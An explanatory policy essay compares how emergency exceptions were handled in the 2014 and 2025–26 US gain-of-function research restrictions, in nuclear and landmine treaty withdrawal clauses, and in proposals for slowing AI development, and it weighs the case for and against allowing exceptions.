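People may break or repeal a slowdown that offers no lawful way to meet an emergency, but a slowdown with an exception that is easy to use may not slow anything. American officials have faced this choice repeatedly since 2014 over research on dangerous viruses, and they have tried both a broad exception and no exception.

### The 2014 pause on virus research

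Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Some of it makes viruses more harmful or contagious so that scientists can learn which natural changes to watch for. In 2014, after mishaps with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the US government stopped releasing new money for studies likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) announced the pause on October 17. Work under government contracts had to stop, but researchers with existing grants could decide for themselves whether to pause.

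The pause allowed exceptions from the start. The head of the agency that had chosen to fund a study could let it continue by determining in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Nobody had to declare an emergency first. Under guidance from the U.S. Government (2014), researchers were to apply to the agency's staff, who would pass plausible cases to the head.

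NIH initially identified 18 projects that the pause might cover, and the number later rose to 21. NIH's director, Francis Collins, said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* that ten of these eventually received money through case-by-case exemptions. Nearly half is a large share for an exception meant for urgent work, but it does not prove that officials were careless, since MERS was still infecting people in those years.

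The pause also avoided some pressure for exceptions by covering very little. It left out disease surveillance, most studies of natural viruses, computer modeling and every virus except the three named. The West African Ebola epidemic was spreading when the pause began, but Ebola researchers needed no exception.

Officials planned to spend 12 months on a review and to end the pause once they had adopted a new policy, but the process took 38 months. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, the day the health department issued rules for reviewing proposals for such research. Research could therefore resume once officials finished a procedure, even if no one had shown that the research had become safer.

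Collins called the new rules "just a way of regularizing the process" of approving these studies. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, considered them a small step forward but thought a proper review would reject such experiments. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers, objected that officials had to find the risks justified but not outweighed by the benefits.

The new review covered less research than the pause. The pause applied to studies likely to make one of the three viruses either more harmful or more contagious, while the new rules applied only to pathogens likely to be both highly contagious and highly dangerous. *Research Reviews*, from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office, reports that the review group examined only four projects while the rules were in force, including two that had been subject to the pause. Officials can thus loosen a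 restriction considerably by narrowing its definitions, without granting any exceptions.

### From an exception to a ban

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research on any pathogen. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) told agency heads to notify its science office of any exceptions so that it could review them. Six weeks later, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) told researchers that NIH would not accept requests for exceptions.

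The permanent policy followed in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous research and states that nobody should conduct it "in any circumstance". Agencies may fund borderline research if an independent body first confirms that the ban does not cover it.

| | 2014 pause | 2025 suspension | 2026 policy |
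|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for an exception | Urgent need for public health or national security | Left to agencies, and NIH took no requests | None for banned research |
| Who decides | Head of the funding agency | Head of the agency, with White House review | Funding agency, on the review body's advice, for borderline research |
| What an emergency changes | The study can go ahead | Nothing at NIH | Review of borderline research takes 30 days instead of 90 |
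| When the restriction ends | On adoption of a new policy, after 38 months | Once agencies have put the new policy into practice | No end date, but a review at least every four years |

Under the 2026 policy, officials decide faster in an emergency, but the limits on what they may approve stay the same. An emergency use authorization, by contrast, lets regulators temporarily accept weaker evidence. The faster review is harder to abuse, but it doesn't help if the urgent work is banned. Reviewers might then feel pressure to classify a dangerous study as borderline. The policy is too new to have a record in emergencies.

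### Leaving a treaty

Arms treaties usually deal with emergencies by letting a country leave. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member may withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events.

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw. It held talks with the United States and suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and argued that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The three months' notice gave diplomats time to work out a compromise in 1993, but ten years later the notice requirement did not stop a determined government, which had built up its nuclear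 program while it was a member.

The United States has used similar clauses to leave two treaties, both with six months' notice. It withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the danger of attack by hostile states and terrorists, and from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations. Sixteen days after the second withdrawal, it tested a type of missile that the treaty had banned. A notice period therefore delays a banned activity, but a country can use that time to prepare for it.

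The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is stricter. A country that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all at peace, left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia. Ukraine could not lawfully leave during its war. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty, although no clause provides for this.

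For AI, the notice period would have to be much longer than the time a country needs to gain a decisive lead. By Forethought's figures for Plan A, an intelligence explosion in 2033 could take about two weeks. Three months' notice would give other countries time to respond before the explosion began, but they would have very little time once it had started.

### What the AI proposals provide

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published draft treaties that would limit the computing power used to train AI, with no end date. Officials could exempt activities they considered safe, such as some medical technology, but the drafts have no general exception for urgent needs. As under the nuclear treaty, a country could withdraw over extraordinary events, but it would have to give a year's notice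 and help ensure that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. The second requirement would close the gap that North Korea used, but only if other countries enforced it, since a government that leaves because it urgently wants stronger AI is unlikely to hand over its chips.

PauseAI, an international campaign group, wants training of the most powerful general models to stop until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. This test for resuming is hard to apply because people have not agreed on what would prove that a model is safe, and they could argue about democratic control indefinitely.

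Plan A has a rough end date and a test for resuming, but no set procedure for an emergency. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how the United States and China could destroy each other's chips, but not how they would settle a dispute before reaching that point.

In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want it banned. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. One of the plan's creators replied to the essay that countries would have to "muddle through" case by case, and that this would still be better than the present situation. That may be true of slow disputes, but in an emergency there would be little time to bargain, and each side would have reason to suspect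 the other of exaggerating the need.

Amodei's waiting periods end automatically, though he has said Anthropic's 14-day wait could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). As Häggström quotes it, the rule applies only to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Anthropic could therefore let scientists use a new model against an epidemic on the first day of the wait without breaking the rule. The rule restricts so little that it needs few exceptions, like the 2014 pause, which did not cover Ebola.

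OpenAI's proposal sets a test, "sufficient safeguards", but no date, and the limits would change over time. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, commented that OpenAI was in effect proposing no limits. He is probably right if the companies judge their own safeguards, but he overstates the problem if an independent body judges them.

| Proposal | Emergency exception | End date | Test for resuming |
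|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaties | No general one, but a right to withdraw | None | No fixed test |
| PauseAI | None | None | Safe development under democratic control |
| Plan A | None set out, disputes settled case by case | After about a decade | Confidence that AI systems are trustworthy |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | Little need, as only AI research has to wait | 60 to 90 days per model, unless an agency lengthens it | None |
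| Anthropic's own wait | Little need, for the same reason | 14 days per model | None |
| OpenAI's limits | None in its two main principles | None | Sufficient safeguards |

### Why silence matters

The most restrictive proposals give the least detail about emergencies. A study from Chatham House, a London policy institute, gives reason to doubt that governments could agree on an exception when they needed one. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) used published work and interviews with experts to examine the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that crises speed up the use of existing legal powers, international forums and emergency procedures, but "rarely create them from scratch".

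In the financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries led the response, and the new Financial Stability Board grew out of an existing forum. Wilkinson and colleagues advise governments to prepare for an AI crisis by drafting treaty texts and defining what would trigger emergency powers. They also warn that the chance for agreement is brief, and that countries left out of the negotiations may have to accept rules made by others.

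The study's three selected cases cannot establish a general law, and the study is about how a crisis could produce new controls on AI rather than relax old ones. But other cases fit its finding. The emergency use authorization existed long before COVID-19, and the clause that let Belgium keep two reactors open existed long before the 2022 gas shortage. The OSRD does not fit, because Roosevelt created it for the war.

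If a slowdown has no emergency procedure, officials will probably use whatever power they already have. Under a treaty, that may be the right to withdraw, which ends all of the country's obligations even if the emergency required relief from only one.

### The case for having no exception

If a restriction allows emergency exceptions, everyone who dislikes it has a reason to describe their wishes as urgent. Suppose a slowdown lasts ten years, one plausible emergency arises each year, and officials have a 10% chance of granting an exception each time. The chance that they never grant one is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. During the 2014 pause, officials granted exceptions in 10 of 21 cases. At that rate, the chance of never granting one in ten years would be less than 1 in 600.

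In virus research, each exemption released a single project and left the other restrictions in place. But an exempted AI training run would leave behind a model that people could copy, steal or use to build a stronger one. That model would still exist after the emergency ended, perhaps only months later. One mistaken exception could undo much of what a slowdown had gained.

Exceptions could also weaken trust between countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a nuclear attack, but experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. If China announced an emergency training run for vaccine research, American officials could not easily tell whether it was also trying to get ahead. Under a ban without exceptions, any such run would be a violation, so nobody would have to judge its purpose.

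These are good reasons to refuse exceptions for training stronger models, but the refusal might not hold. Ukraine had agreed to a mine treaty that countries can't leave while they are at war, yet it stopped observing the treaty's limits during a war. Governments facing mass deaths or military defeat would probably treat an AI agreement the same way.

A narrower exception could cover the use of existing models. Officials could give named hospitals, laboratories or power companies access to a model for a fixed period, much as Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview. Someone other than the developer should decide, to avoid the conflict of interest that arose in 2014, when the agencies that funded the research also judged requests for exceptions. A shorter deadline, as in the 2026 virus policy, would speed up the decision without lowering the standard.

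Such an exception would relieve most of the pressure from a pandemic or a wave of cyberattacks, but would increase the risk of theft and misuse. It would not be enough if a country outside the agreement built a dangerous AI that only a stronger model could counter. The parties would then have to decide together whether to train that stronger model. A treaty could at least settle in advance who takes part in the decision, what evidence they need and who controls the finished model.
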